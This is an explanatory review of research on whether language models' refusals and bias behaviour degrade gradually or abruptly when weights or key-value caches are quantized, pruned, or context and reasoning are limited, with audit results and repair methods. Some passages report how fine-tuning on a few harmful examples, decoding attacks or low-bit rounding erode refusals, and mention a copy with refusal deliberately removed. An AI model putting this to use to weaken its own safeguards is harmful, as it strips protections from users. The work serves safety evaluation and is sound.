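# Do safety failures arrive suddenly when a language model's precision, size, context or compute is reduced?

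## What is reduced, what is measured, and what counts as a threshold?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes each token from the text so far and from billions of stored numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers train most public models to refuse harmful requests and avoid stereotypes, and they usually test this on the full-size model, which stores each weight in 16 bits. That version needs a lot of memory and computation, so companies and private users often store the weights less precisely, use a smaller model trained to imitate the original, or limit how much text the original can read or how much it can reason. Studies disagree about how well safety training still works after these changes. It is also unclear whether its effect weakens gradually or fails suddenly at a particular point, and whether the usual quality checks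 would detect the loss.

People commonly use a different version of a model from the one its developers tested. *QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) describes the normal practice as evaluating a model at full precision, then releasing a copy 3 to 14 times smaller. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) reports that models with rounded weights rose from 3.8% of downloads in 2024 to 12.2% in 2025 on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. The sample covers popular models of every kind, including image and speech models. Three groups that mostly repackage other developers' models accounted for over 22% of recent downloads.

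Customers who pay for access to the same model may get it at different precisions. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists 21 commercial services that sell Qwen3.8-27B. Two advertise 16-bit weights, ten advertise 8-bit, three advertise 4-bit, and six do not state a precision.

A label such as "4-bit" also doesn't identify a single version of a model. Wang and Buyya (2026), in *EvoCache*, audited 1,000 popular repositories of GGUF files, a common format for running models on personal computers. In 738 cases, different publishers offered the same model at the same quantization setting, and in 724 of those the publishers had no identical file in common. Part of the difference comes from calibration data, the sample text that a converter runs through the model to decide which weights to preserve most accurately. The audit didn't test whether the files behaved differently. Rane (2026),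 in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, did compare behaviour, though on an image classifier, and found that two 8-bit copies made with the same recipe but different calibration samples disagreed on 3.44% of images. A safety result therefore applies to one build, meaning a particular reduced copy made by one method with one setting, and not to "the 4-bit version" of a model.

### The reductions

Quantization stores a model's numbers with fewer bits by rounding each to one of a small set of values. If the weights lie between −1 and 1, and the allowed values are evenly spaced and include both ends, then b bits give 2^b values separated by 2^b − 1 gaps, each 2/(2^b − 1) wide.

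| Bits | Values on the grid | Gap between values | A weight of 0.10 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | 0.008 | 0.098 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.133 | 0.067 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.286 | 0.143 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.667 | 0.333 |

Removing a bit more than doubles the gap between adjacent values, by a factor of 2.01 from 8 bits to 7, 2.14 from 4 to 3, and 2.33 from 3 to 2. The absolute increase grows much faster, from 0.008 between 8 and 7 bits to 0.381 between 3 and 2. At 2 bits, every weight between 0 and 0.667 rounds to 0.333. The largest possible rounding error is half a gap, so it grows with each bit removed, but the error for an individual weight can shrink. For example, a weight of 0.30 rounds to 0.429 at 3 bits and to 0.333 at 2.

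Quantizers used in practice refine this scheme by splitting the weights into blocks, giving each block its own scale, and often keeping sensitive parts at higher precision. These refinements are one reason a build's label can differ from its true bits per weight (the average storage used for each parameter). The arithmetic of the gap still applies inside each block.

The same rounding can be applied to the key-value cache, which stores the attention data for earlier tokens that a model reads when it writes the next one. The cache grows with the conversation and takes up most of the memory in long ones. Rounding it doesn't change the weights, but it adds error to the model's record of what the user has written. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, explain how this can damage some information more than the rest. If a whole layer shares one scale,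 the channel (one coordinate of the stored vectors) with the widest range sets the size of all 2^b − 1 steps at b bits. A channel whose values vary little then spans only a few steps, so rounding removes most of its information.

Pruning removes parameters from a trained model. Some methods set individual weights to zero, while others delete whole rows and columns of the weight matrices or drop the last few layers. The natural measure of the reduction is the share of parameters removed. Distillation instead trains a new, smaller student model on the outputs of a larger teacher, so the student learns only from what those outputs show.

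The remaining reductions leave the model itself unchanged and limit its context or its reasoning. An operator can shorten the context, which is the text the model can read, by deleting or summarising older parts. If a deleted part contained an instruction, the model can no longer follow it. An operator can also limit reasoning, the intermediate working that many models write before they answer, by capping tokens or lowering an effort setting.

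According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, two changes in March 2026 reduced the compute and context its coding tool used. On March 4, the company lowered the default reasoning effort to cut delays. On March 26, it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour, but a bug made the tool clear reasoning again on every later turn. Users complained that the tool had become less intelligent and more forgetful. At first, neither the company's own use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems. The complaints were about coding quality, not safety, but they show that a reduction can reach users without any change to the model's weights.

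### How researchers measure the damage

In a refusal test, a model replies to a set of harmful requests, and a judge labels each reply as a refusal or as compliance. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that the model declines. Xu and colleagues, for instance, used 520 requests from the standard AdvBench set. They generated up to 256 tokens per reply with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. Their judge was WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter model trained for this kind of labelling.

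The choice of judge can change both the measured failure rate and its trend, so using the same judge throughout a study doesn't guarantee that the trend is sound. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), eight attacks on three models had a mean success rate of 68.3%, 26.8% or 20.0%, depending on which of three scoring procedures was used. Ferrara found that the trend also depended on the judge when measuring stereotypes in open-ended answers. As the weights were reduced from 4 bits towards 1, the share of answers that one judge rated as stereotyped rose from 4.2% to 7.8%. A second judge, rating the same answers, put the share at 23.8% at the start and 26.6% at the end, with almost no change between the two lowest settings.

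The software that runs the model also affects the results. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) cites a survey by Pape and colleagues in which changing only the inference engine shifted the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals) by 8.9 percentage points. If two builds ran on different software, a drop of a few points between them is therefore weak evidence that the builds themselves differ.

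Direct safety tests take effort, so many developers rely on a proxy, a measure used in place of the safety behaviour itself. The two common proxies are accuracy, the share of test questions a model answers correctly, and perplexity. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard definition of perplexity, which is the exponential of the average negative log probability that the model assigned to each actual token of a reference text. Lower perplexity is better. A perplexity of 4 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to the correct tokens was one in four. If perplexity rises by 3%, that mean probability falls by about 3%.

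Dutta and colleagues call these capability measures, because each describes one model on its own. A distance measure compares the reduced model with the original, prompt by prompt. The simplest one counts flips, which are prompts where the two models' outcomes differ. Below are the results for ten harmful requests, with R for a refusal and C for compliance.

| Prompt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
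|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | R | R | R | R | R | R | R | C | C | C |
| Reduced | R | R | R | R | R | C | C | R | C | C |

The original model refuses seven of the ten requests and the reduced model refuses six, so the net shift, the change in the refusal rate after opposite flips cancel, is −10 percentage points. The churn, the share of all prompts that flip in either direction, is 30%, because prompts 6, 7 and 8 all changed. Xu and colleagues report a third measure, the share of the original refusals that turned into compliance, which here is two out of seven, or 29%. All three figures are correct, but a reader who mistakes the net shift for either of the others will be off by a factor of about three.

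If a build loses L refusals and gains G among N prompts, churn is (L + G)/N and net shift is (G − L)/N. *HiFA4* (2026) gives the same relation for accuracy, where the change equals the number of answers that rounding corrected minus the number it made wrong, divided by the number of questions. Churn can therefore be large even when the overall rate barely changes. In one of Rane's 8-bit image classifiers, 4.07% of 7,854 decisions flipped, but accuracy moved by only 0.15 points because the conversion corrected 102 errors and introduced 114. The other hundred or so flips swapped one wrong label for another. Dutta and colleagues don't count such cases, so flip rates from different papers are not always comparable. They found a similar pattern in language models. Across six quantization schemes and seven tasks, accuracy changed by at most 2% while up to 13.6% of answers flipped.

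### Three meanings of "abrupt"

A statement that safety "collapsed abruptly at 3 bits" could mean that the model switched from refusing a particular prompt to complying with it at that precision. It could also mean that the refusal rate fell steeply as the dose increased, where the dose is the size of the reduction or of the numerical error it causes. Or it could mean that refusals fell steeply relative to a proxy such as perplexity, so that a tiny rise in perplexity came with a large loss of safety.

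The claim about a particular prompt is true of every yes-or-no decision that changes at all, so it isn't evidence of anything. For example, the probability that a reply opens with a refusal might fall smoothly from 0.9 to 0.1 as rounding gets coarser, with compliance taking up the rest. Under greedy decoding, the model refuses until that probability falls below 0.5 and complies from then on. The outcome jumps even though the probability changes smoothly, because the judge has only two labels to give. A decision's margin is its distance from the crossing point.

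How the refusal rate changes depends on where the crossings of many prompts lie. Suppose the original model refuses all of 1,000 harmful requests, and each request flips once and stays flipped. If F(d) is the share whose crossing comes at or before dose d, the refusal rate at that dose is 1 − F(d), and it falls fastest where the crossings are most concentrated. If the crossings are spread evenly, the rate declines in a straight line. If 900 of them lie between two neighbouring settings, the rate drops by 90 percentage points between those settings. Each individual flip is equally sudden in both cases. Real prompts are messier, because some flip the other way and some may flip back at a coarser setting (as the weight of 0.30 did better at 2 bits than at 3), but a sudden flip in one prompt still does not imply a sudden drop in the rate.

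Verma limited the length of Qwen3-8B's replies to 1,319 school-level math problems. The model solved 4.85% of them with a limit of 128 tokens, 51.55% with 256, 92.04% with 512 and 93.18% with 1,024. Each problem switches from failed to solved roughly when the limit becomes long enough for the reply to reach its answer. Accuracy rises steeply between 128 and 512 tokens because most replies reach their answers in that range. If the lengths had varied more widely, accuracy would have risen gradually, even though each problem would still have switched abruptly from failed to solved.

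A threshold is a dose of reduction beyond which behaviour changes much faster than it did before. To show one, a study needs several doses and a sensible horizontal axis, and the number of bits can be a misleading one. Suppose a model's refusal rate fell in proportion to the gap between rounding levels, at a hypothetical 60 points per unit of gap. It would fall by half a point at 8 bits, 8 points at 4 bits, 17 at 3 and 40 at 2. These losses would form a straight line if plotted against the gap, but would look like a sudden collapse if plotted against bits.

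Some reported drops are far too large for that explanation alone. When Xu and colleagues rounded the key-value cache of Gemma-2-9B, 0.8% of its refusals turned into compliance at 3 bits and 91.8% at 2. Going from 3 bits to 2 widens the gap between values by a factor of 2.33, so a proportional response would have raised the rate from 0.8% to about 1.9%. The jump would be this large if many refusals turned into compliance within a narrow range of precision. But one bit is a large change at such low precision, and two measurements cannot locate a threshold between them or show how sharp it is.

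Steepness relative to a proxy can be measured from a single reduced build, without testing several levels of reduction. In the same experiments, Mistral-7B with a 4-bit cache lost 15.2% of its refusals on AdvBench while its perplexity was 1.03 times the original value. That is a large loss of safety for a small change in perplexity, but it doesn't show whether the loss came suddenly as bits were removed. If a model lost two points of refusal with every bit removed and its perplexity did not change, a plot of refusal against perplexity would be a vertical line even though refusal fell steadily with each bit.

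### Quiet and loud failures

A loss of safety behaviour is quiet if the quality measure used as a proxy for safety stays near its original value, and loud if that measure collapses too. The cutoff for "near" is a convention. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, labels a build "hidden-danger" if measured quality improves or falls by no more than 2 percentage points while refusal drops by at least 10 points. One 4-bit build of the small model phi-2 met that rule, with text quality up by 3.21 points and refusal down by 55.45. Two 4-bit builds of Qwen2.5-1.5B failed loudly, losing both quality and safety, so an ordinary quality check would have rejected them.

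The cutoffs are round numbers, and different ones would move a few borderline builds from one group to the other. The choice of proxy matters more. Kadadekar's quality score measures how closely a reply resembles a reference text, and a failure that is quiet by that score could still come with a large change in perplexity. Calling a failure "quiet" is therefore incomplete without naming the measure.

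A proxy can also worsen sharply while safety barely changes. Xu and colleagues found that the perplexity of LLaMA-3.1-8B rose to 31.0 with a 3-bit cache, but only 1.7% of its refusals flipped. With Qwen-2.5-7B, however, perplexity rose to 1,803 times its original value at 6 bits, just as refusals began to collapse.

Whether a failure is abrupt is separate from whether it is quiet, meaning that standard measures such as perplexity or accuracy miss it. Gemma-2's jump between 3 and 2 bits was as abrupt as any on record, but it was not quiet, because perplexity also worsened drastically at that setting. When Dutta and colleagues removed the last layers of Llama2-13b one after another, flips on a general-knowledge test rose steadily from the first layer removed, almost in a straight line, while accuracy on the same questions hardly changed. The test used ordinary exam questions rather than harmful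 requests.

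## Do models refuse less when their weights are rounded?

Most audited models refuse about as often with 4-bit weights as with 16-bit weights. A minority refuse much less, and a few refuse slightly more. The drops tend to be larger below 4 bits, but few audits test models at that precision. Researchers have disagreed about the size of the problem since at least 2024, when Hong and colleagues judged moderate quantization largely benign in *Decoding Compressed Trust*. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what each team compared and how it recognised a refusal.

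### Results at 8 and 4 bits

The broadest test, which also had the most reassuring result, is *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026). It covered nine chat models from six families at three precisions and six sampling temperatures, with only one of the 162 combinations missing. (A higher temperature makes a model pick less probable tokens more often.) A panel of six models judged about 322,000 replies. The 4-bit builds used AWQ, a method that rescales the most influential weights so that rounding harms them less. In seven of the nine models, the 4-bit build's attack success rate (the share of harmful requests it fulfilled) was no higher than the original's. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, already the least safe of the nine, whose rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

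Rounding weights to 4 bits reduces refusals more in very small models. Abbas, Zia and Windridge tested eight models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters on the 520 AdvBench requests (*Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, 2026). At 4 bits, four refused significantly less and none refused significantly more. SmolLM2-1.7B's refusal rate fell the most, by 18.5 percentage points. At 8 bits, that model's refusal rate was the only one to change significantly, rising by 10.2 points.

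Three of the four models that lost refusals belong to the SmolLM2 family, and the only model that clearly lost refusals in the larger study was a SmolLM3. Among the other small models, Gemma-3-1B lost 6.2 points, while Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B stayed within one point of their originals. Small size alone therefore doesn't predict the loss. How a family was trained to refuse may matter more, though neither study tested that.

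The same model can also refuse more or less after rounding, depending on who rounds it and how. Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, gave Qwen3-4B 300 requests from SORRY-Bench, a collection of requests that a model should decline. The 16-bit original fulfilled 14.67% of them, an AWQ build 11.00%, and a 4-bit build made by a plainer method 19.00%. The two builds differ from the original by only 11 and 13 replies, so chance could explain both gaps. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) also reports that a 4-bit build of Llama-3.2-3B complied less than its original, while one of Qwen2.5-3B complied more.

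Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) compared rounding methods most directly, in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*. They rounded Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B in several ways and asked each resulting model the 1,067 provocative questions in their OpenSafetyMini set. Besides AWQ, they used QUIK, which leaves certain influential weights unrounded, and two vector quantization methods, QuIP# and AQLM, which round small groups of weights jointly to the nearest entry in a list of stored patterns. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model then judged whether each answer was safe, and an answer could be safe without being a refusal.

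| Build | Llama-3.1-8B, safe answers | Mistral-7B, safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 93.06% | 84.82% |
| 4-bit AWQ | 89.50% | 83.13% |
| 4-bit QUIK | 93.25% | 76.38% |
| 4-bit QuIP# | 84.44% | 79.48% |
| 2-bit AQLM | 89.03% | 77.88% |
| 2-bit QuIP# | 84.25% | 70.10% |

QUIK was the safest 4-bit method for Llama but the least safe for Mistral. For Llama, a 2-bit AQLM build gave safe answers more often than a 4-bit QuIP# build, so the number of bits alone doesn't reliably predict which build is safer.

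### Why the audits disagree

By contrast, *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that every quantization method tested weakened safety, even at 8 bits. Llama-2-7B-Chat fulfilled 0.3% of harmful requests before quantization. It fulfilled 16.9% when quantized to 4 bits with LLM-QAT, 18.5% with AQLM and 42.3% with QLoRA.

All three methods in this study rounded the weights and also trained the model further on sample conversations, which can damage refusals by itself. After Chen and colleagues trained the 16-bit Llama on ten harmful examples, without rounding, it fulfilled 50.0% of requests. The 4-bit figures above come from training on harmless conversations. Chen and colleagues give no 16-bit result for that case, so we can't directly separate the effect of training from the effect of rounding. After the same training, the 8-bit builds already fulfilled 15.1%, 17.1% and 41.7%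 of requests, and going down to 4 bits added less than two percentage points in each case. If 8-bit rounding does as little harm here as in other audits, this suggests that training caused most of the loss.

*Toward Safe Quantization-Aware Fine-tuning*, a 2026 ICML paper, reports that quantized models lose their safety training more easily during later training than full-precision models do. The figures from Chen and colleagues partly support this. After training on ten harmful examples, the three 4-bit builds of Llama fulfilled between 71.2% and 85.3% of requests, compared with 50.0% for the original. But after a hundred examples, the original fulfilled 80.3% and the 4-bit AQLM build only slightly more, at 81.9%.

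Their AWQ result has a different problem, because one of their tables compares a 4-bit model under attack with an original that wasn't attacked. AWQ involves no further training, so the team tested it with a decoding attack, which varies settings such as temperature until a model complies. The 4-bit model fulfilled 42.4% of requests under this attack, and the table lists 0.3% for the original without it. Under the same attack, the original fulfilled 25.1%, so the rise was 17.3 points, not 42.1. Across the six decoding settings they tried, the rise ranged from 4.5 to 17.3 points. That is still a real loss, and a larger one than Prasad and Pal found with AWQ in most of their models.

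The judge can manufacture part of an effect. Abbas and colleagues give the arithmetic. Let r be the true refusal rate, s the share of real refusals that a detector catches, and c the share of other replies that it correctly leaves alone. The detector then reports a refusal rate of

s × r + (1 − c) × (1 − r).

The detector's mistakes can shrink a real difference between the original and the rounded model, but they can create a false one only if s or c changes with precision. Suppose both models truly refuse 80% of requests and the detector never mistakes another response for a refusal. It catches 90% of the original's refusals but only 75% of the rounded model's, because rounding has changed how that model words them. The measured refusal rate then falls from 72% to 60%, although the true rate is still 80%.

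Their own first detector, which searched the first 200 characters of a reply for 30 stock phrases, failed in these ways. One family of models wrote "can't" with a curly apostrophe that wasn't in the phrase list, and some refusals began only after a long preamble. The detector caught a third of the refusals that human annotators labeled in a sample deliberately chosen to include these cases. With a corrected detector, refusal fell by an average of 4.7 points at 4 bits. After calibration against the human labels, refusal fell by 3.6 points and harmful compliance rose by only 2.6, because some replies neither refused nor helped. The two annotators agreed only modestly on 100 replies, so the 2.6 is uncertain. WildGuard, the classifier that Xu and colleagues also used, measured a 3.0-point rise in harmful compliance when applied to every reply.

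A related error is counting garbled text as compliance. The 4-bit build of Qwen3-1.7B in *Jagged Robustness* appeared to fulfil 77.56% of SORRY-Bench requests, up from 56.67%. But 42% of its replies were so repetitive that Agnihotri and colleagues marked them as incoherent. The two shares add up to 119.56%, so at least 19.6% of all replies must have counted as both incoherent and compliant, which is almost as large as the whole 20.9-point rise. A looping reply may still contain something harmful, but many of these probably did not. The build's success rate on a coding test also fell from 41.46% to 9.15%, so the failure was easy to notice.

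Random variation in sampling also makes small differences hard to interpret. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four models under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts drew a refusal under some combinations and compliance under others, with no change to the weights. Prasad and Pal found that temperature caused more unstable decisions than quantization did. Greedy decoding removes sampling noise, but other noise remains. Abbas and colleagues found that with LLM.int8(), a common 8-bit method, a model's answer to a multiple-choice question could depend on which other questions were in the same batch. Rearranging the batch changed 57% to 119% as many answers as quantization did.

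These explanations do not account for every large loss. The refusal rate of the 4-bit build of phi-2 in Kadadekar's audit fell by 55 points, and the 18.5-point loss in SmolLM2-1.7B was measured with the corrected detector.

### Results below 4 bits

A comparison of 16 bits with 4 can't reveal a threshold, and adding 8 bits helps little, because the steps that matter are probably lower. Chen and colleagues went furthest, with four reduced precisions of Llama-2-7B-Chat. These are the shares of harmful requests it fulfilled:

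| Method | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWQ | 10.5% | 17.4% | 29.5% | 38.6% |
| LLM-QAT | 15.1% | 16.9% | 25.4% | 36.9% |
| AQLM | 17.1% | 18.5% | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| QLoRA | 41.7% | 42.3% | 67.3% | 82.0% |

They say the rise is steepest between 4 and 3 bits and slows after that. In points per bit, this is true of AWQ and QLoRA, but LLM-QAT and AQLM rose more between 3 and 2 bits.

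The description fits better if the horizontal axis is the gap between neighbouring rounding levels. On the evenly spaced grid tabulated earlier, this gap widens two and a half times as much between 3 and 2 bits as between 4 and 3. Plotted this way, all four methods rise fastest between 4 and 3 bits. AWQ, for example, gained 55 points per unit of gap between 8 and 4 bits, 79 between 4 and 3, and 24 between 3 and 2. QLoRA's slopes over the same intervals were 5, 164 and 39. The conversion is rough because some of these methods don't use an evenly spaced grid. For one model, it suggests a gentle bend with AWQ and something closer to a threshold just below 4 bits with QLoRA. Both are much less steep than the jump that Xu and colleagues saw with Gemma-2's key-value cache.

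Kharinaev and colleagues applied only QuIP# at both 4 and 2 bits, so it is the only method they tested at more than two levels of precision, counting the original model. Llama's share of safe answers fell 8.6 points between the original model and the 4-bit version, then another 0.2 between 4 and 2 bits. Mistral's fell 5.3 points and then 9.4. The pattern also depended on the questions. On XSafety, the older and easier collection from which the team selected OpenSafetyMini, Llama lost 4.5 points and then 4.2, which looks like a steady decline.

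Human raters found a larger drop in safety at 2 bits than the automatic judge, Gemma 2, did. Five linguists rated 90.59% of the original Llama's answers safe, 7.36% unsafe and 0.69% gibberish or repetition. For the 2-bit QuIP# build, the figures were 78.81%, 13.45% and 6.28%. Unsafe answers nearly doubled, and gibberish accounted for almost half of the drop in safe answers. That drop was 11.8 points according to the humans and 8.8 according to Gemma 2, although the two agreed on 92% of answers overall. Without the gibberish, the human figure is 7.1 points, so the reported loss of safety depends on who rates the answers and whether gibberish is counted.

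| Study | Models | Methods | Bits | Prompts | Judge | Effect at 4 bits | Can it show a curve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kharinaev and colleagues | 7B and 8B | AWQ, QUIK, QuIP#, AQLM | 16, 4, 2 | 1,067 questions | Gemma 2 27B, five human raters | Fewer safe answers in 5 of 6 builds | Barely, for QuIP# only |
| Chen and colleagues | Two of 7B | AWQ, AQLM, LLM-QAT, QLoRA | 16, 8, 4, 3, 2 | AdvBench | Text matching, checked with a classifier | More compliance in every build | Yes, coarsely, for one model |
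| Prasad and Pal | Nine, from six families | GPTQ at 8 bits, AWQ at 4 | 16, 8, 4 | About 2,000 replies per configuration | Six models | Same or less compliance in 7 of 9 models | No, the method changes with the bits |
| Abbas and colleagues | Eight, 0.135B to 1.7B | LLM.int8() at 8 bits, NF4 at 4 | 16, 8, 4 | 520 from AdvBench | Keywords, classifiers, two human annotators | Significantly less refusal in 4 of 8 models | No, the method changes with the bits |
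| Agnihotri and colleagues | 1.7B and 4B | Plain rounding, AWQ | 16, 8, 4 | 300 or 450 from SORRY-Bench | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | More compliance in 3 of 4 builds | No, nothing below 4 bits |

### Repairing a rounded model

Chen and colleagues also propose a repair, which gives *Q-resafe* its name. It sends a set of prompts to both the original and the rounded model. For each prompt, it marks the original's reply as preferred and the rounded model's as rejected, so no human labeling is needed. It then scores every weight by multiplying it by the gradient of the prediction error with respect to that weight. A high score means that a small proportional change in the weight would change the model's replies a lot. It selects the highest-scoring weights, 60% by default, and repeats the selection every 1,000 steps because the scores drift.

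The repair then trains a correction using direct preference optimisation, a standard method that makes preferred replies more probable relative to rejected ones. The correction is the product of two smaller matrices. The repair restricts it to the selected weights, rounds it to the same low precision and adds it to the rounded model.

After this treatment, the 4-bit Llama-2 fulfilled 1.8% of harmful requests, close to the original's 0.3%. It fulfilled 5.9% at 3 bits and 12.4% at 2 bits, so the treatment reduces harmful compliance but doesn't stop it from rising as precision falls.

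The team bases the selection step on the idea that a small fraction of weights carries a model's safety behaviour, but its own ablation gives that idea little support. Updating only the top 20% of weights left compliance at 13.9%, and updating the top 40% left it at 5.5%. The selective version also did not make the model safer than ordinary preference training did. On the LLM-QAT build, ordinary training brought compliance to 1.5% and the selective version brought it to 1.6%. The selective version was faster, taking 1.2 GPU hours instead of 9.6.

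For AWQ builds, the team used a training-free variant that keeps the selected weights at 16 bits and rounds the rest to 4. At a temperature of 0.95, this cut compliance from 37.1% to 30.6%, compared with 29.8% for the original model. Keeping a tenth of the weights at 16 bits raises average storage from 4 bits per weight to 5.2, and keeping the default 60% would raise it to 11.2. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) also proposes protecting critical weights, while *Unveiling AI Safety in Fine-tuning Quantized Model* (Le) proposes projecting the quantized parameters back into a subspace associated with safe behaviour.

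Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, intervene before the rounding. They object that converters normally try to reproduce the original's outputs on average, with no special weight on the behaviour that safety training added. Their method builds on a trick that several converters share. A layer multiplies its weights W by its input X, and a converter can insert a matrix T and its inverse without changing the result:

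WX = (WT)(T⁻¹X).

Both sides are equal until the weights are rounded, and then they differ because rounding WT produces different errors from rounding W. The method searches for a T for which the rounding errors harm safety least.

To guide the search it compares three models, namely the rounded one, the safety-trained original, and the earlier pre-trained version that never had safety training. For each piece of sample text it picks out the 500 tokens that the safety-trained model considers most probable, and the 500 whose probabilities differ most between the safety-trained and pre-trained models. The quantity to minimise is

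D(safe, rounded) − 0.75 × D(pre-trained, rounded),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The first term uses the most probable tokens and pulls the rounded model towards the safe one. The second uses the tokens on which the two reference models disagree, and pushes the rounded model away from its untrained ancestor.

When the method rounded both the weights and the intermediate values of Llama-3.1-8B to 4 bits, the model scored 60.1% on SafetyBench, compared with 57.5% for the best competing method and 62.6% for the unrounded model. The method's gains on Llama-2-7B and Qwen2-7B were under one point.

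These scores are weak evidence about refusal, because SafetyBench is a multiple-choice exam about safety and can miss a large change in behaviour. Kharinaev and colleagues gave it to a copy of Llama-3.1-8B from which someone had deliberately removed the tendency to refuse. The copy scored 73.9%, the same as the normal model, but only 63.26% of its answers on OpenSafetyMini were safe, compared with 93.06% of the normal model's. Wee and colleagues also tuned their method on 128 samples of Wikipedia text, which contain few occasions to refuse. The method may well preserve refusals, but only a test with harmful requests could establish that.

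A developer can avoid the need for repair by training a model at 4 bits and releasing it only in that form, so there is no 16-bit original to compare it with. The developer still has to run the safety tests on the 4-bit weights, because tests from a higher-precision stage of training would not cover the released weights. If a third party rounded the weights further, to 3 or 2 bits, that would also create a new, untested build.

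## Do bias, deception and tool use change in the same way?

Rounding can make one of a model's behaviours worse while another improves or stays the same. Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models*, rounded four models in seven ways and gave every build the same set of bias tests. These are their results for LLaMA-3.1-8B, rounded with AWQ:

| Measure | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits |
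|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped lean on ambiguous questions (0 is unbiased) | 3.8 | 5.7 | 7.0 | 13.0 |
| Preference for stereotyped sentences (50 is neutral) | 73.4 | 73.3 | 72.9 | 66.7 |
| Gap between men and women on a yes-or-no income question (0 is equal) | 6.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 9.9 |
| Toxic continuations, % | 88.9 | 88.2 | 76.6 | 52.4 |
| Accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, % | 63.1 | 62.0 | 64.8 | 42.6 |

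Stereotyped answers became more common with each reduction in precision, while toxic writing became less common. The gap between men and women almost closed at 8 and 4 bits but was widest at 3 bits, though that test has only 200 prompts and the team ran it once.

Some of the apparent improvements are doubtful. The toxicity test prompts the model to write something toxic, so a model that follows instructions less well will score better, and the 3-bit AWQ builds did give fewer useful replies. The preference for stereotyped sentences moved towards neutral, but rounding had made both the stereotyped sentences and their opposites less probable. Marcuzzi and colleagues interpret this as the model becoming less certain rather than less biased.

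The curves also differ by model and method. Qwen2.5-14B scored 2.2 on the ambiguous questions at both 16 and 3 bits, while its toxic continuations fell from 56.5% to 19.4%. Using SmoothQuant to round LLaMA's weights to 4 bits and its intermediate values to 8 lowered its score on the ambiguous questions to 2.3, but also reduced its exam accuracy by 15.6 points.

### Stereotyped answers to ambiguous questions

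The ambiguous questions come from BBQ, a benchmark that most of these studies use. Each one describes two people from different social groups and asks for a fact the description doesn't give, such as which of them is the engineer. The correct answer is that it can't be determined.

Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, asked three models 12,148 of these questions at five precisions, with five random seeds each. They selected the questions on which the 16-bit original never gave the stereotyped answer in five runs, then counted how many of those got at least one stereotyped answer after rounding.

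| Model | New stereotyping at 8 bits | 6 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | Perplexity rise at 4 bits | At 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5% | 1.3% | 3.4% | 21.1% | 10.5% | 83.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% | 2.8% | 10.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.2% | 6.0% | 4.0% | 27.5% |

According to the abstract, perplexity rises by less than 3% at 4 bits in all three models, but the paper's table shows that this is true only of Mistral. At 3 bits, perplexity was also the weakest warning of failure in Mistral, where it rose only 10.2% despite a large rise in stereotyping. Phi's failure at 3 bits came with a large rise in perplexity.

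This count can only show harm, because a question with no stereotyped answers can't improve. Rerunning the original model with new seeds would probably also produce a few "new" cases. Rath and Maliakkal don't report that baseline, but the 8-bit figures, all below 1%, suggest it is small. At 3 bits, 21.1% of Phi's previously unbiased questions were affected, and 19.5% of answers across all the previously unbiased questions became stereotyped. The affected questions must therefore have drawn the stereotyped answer about nine times out of ten.

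Rath and Maliakkal conclude that rounded models fall back on stereotypes from their early training. Their averages also fit a simpler explanation, that the models abstained less often and split the extra answers about equally between stereotyped answers and the opposite ones. When precision fell from 16 to 3 bits, the share of "unknown" answers fell from 76.4% to 63.1%, and the share of stereotyped answers rose from 17.5% to 24.2%. The remaining answers, which name the other person, must have risen from 6.1% to 12.7%, a gain of 6.6 points compared with 6.7 for stereotyped answers.

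Their logistic regression can show a trend, but not whether stereotyping rises gradually or jumps at a threshold. It has a single coefficient for precision, so each bit removed raises the log-odds of a stereotyped answer by the same 0.0205. This implies eight times as much change between 16 and 8 bits as between 4 and 3, but new stereotyping rose far more between 4 and 3.

The gap between rounding levels is a more useful horizontal axis. Qwen's new stereotyping rose by 19 points per unit of gap from 6 to 4 bits and by 25 from 4 to 3 bits, so its increase was close to a straight line. Mistral's rate rose from 46 to 79, and Phi's from 21 to 116. Phi therefore shows something like a threshold between 4 and 3 bits, while Qwen shows none between 6 and 3 bits.

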